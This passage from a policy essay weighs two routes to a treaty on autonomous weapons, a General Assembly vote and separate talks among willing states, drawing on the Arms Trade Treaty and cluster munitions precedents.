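The General Assembly can decide by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. Within days the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Governments could do something similar for autonomous weapons, but the 156 votes for the 2025 resolution do not guarantee a majority for binding rules, because that resolution asked for much less.

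Willing states could also negotiate on their own. After the CCW's 2006 review conference did not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, Norway started separate talks, and the participants adopted a ban in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

Prem suggests that another forum could overcome the uncertainty that has held up the CCW, because the participants would already agree that the evidence is strong enough. They could reach agreement faster, but by leaving out the governments with doubts rather than resolving those doubts. Those governments also make many of the weapons. A treaty without them might still stigmatize autonomous weapons and shrink the market for them, and the main producers could join later. Until they did, the treaty would bind mostly countries that were already willing to hold back.
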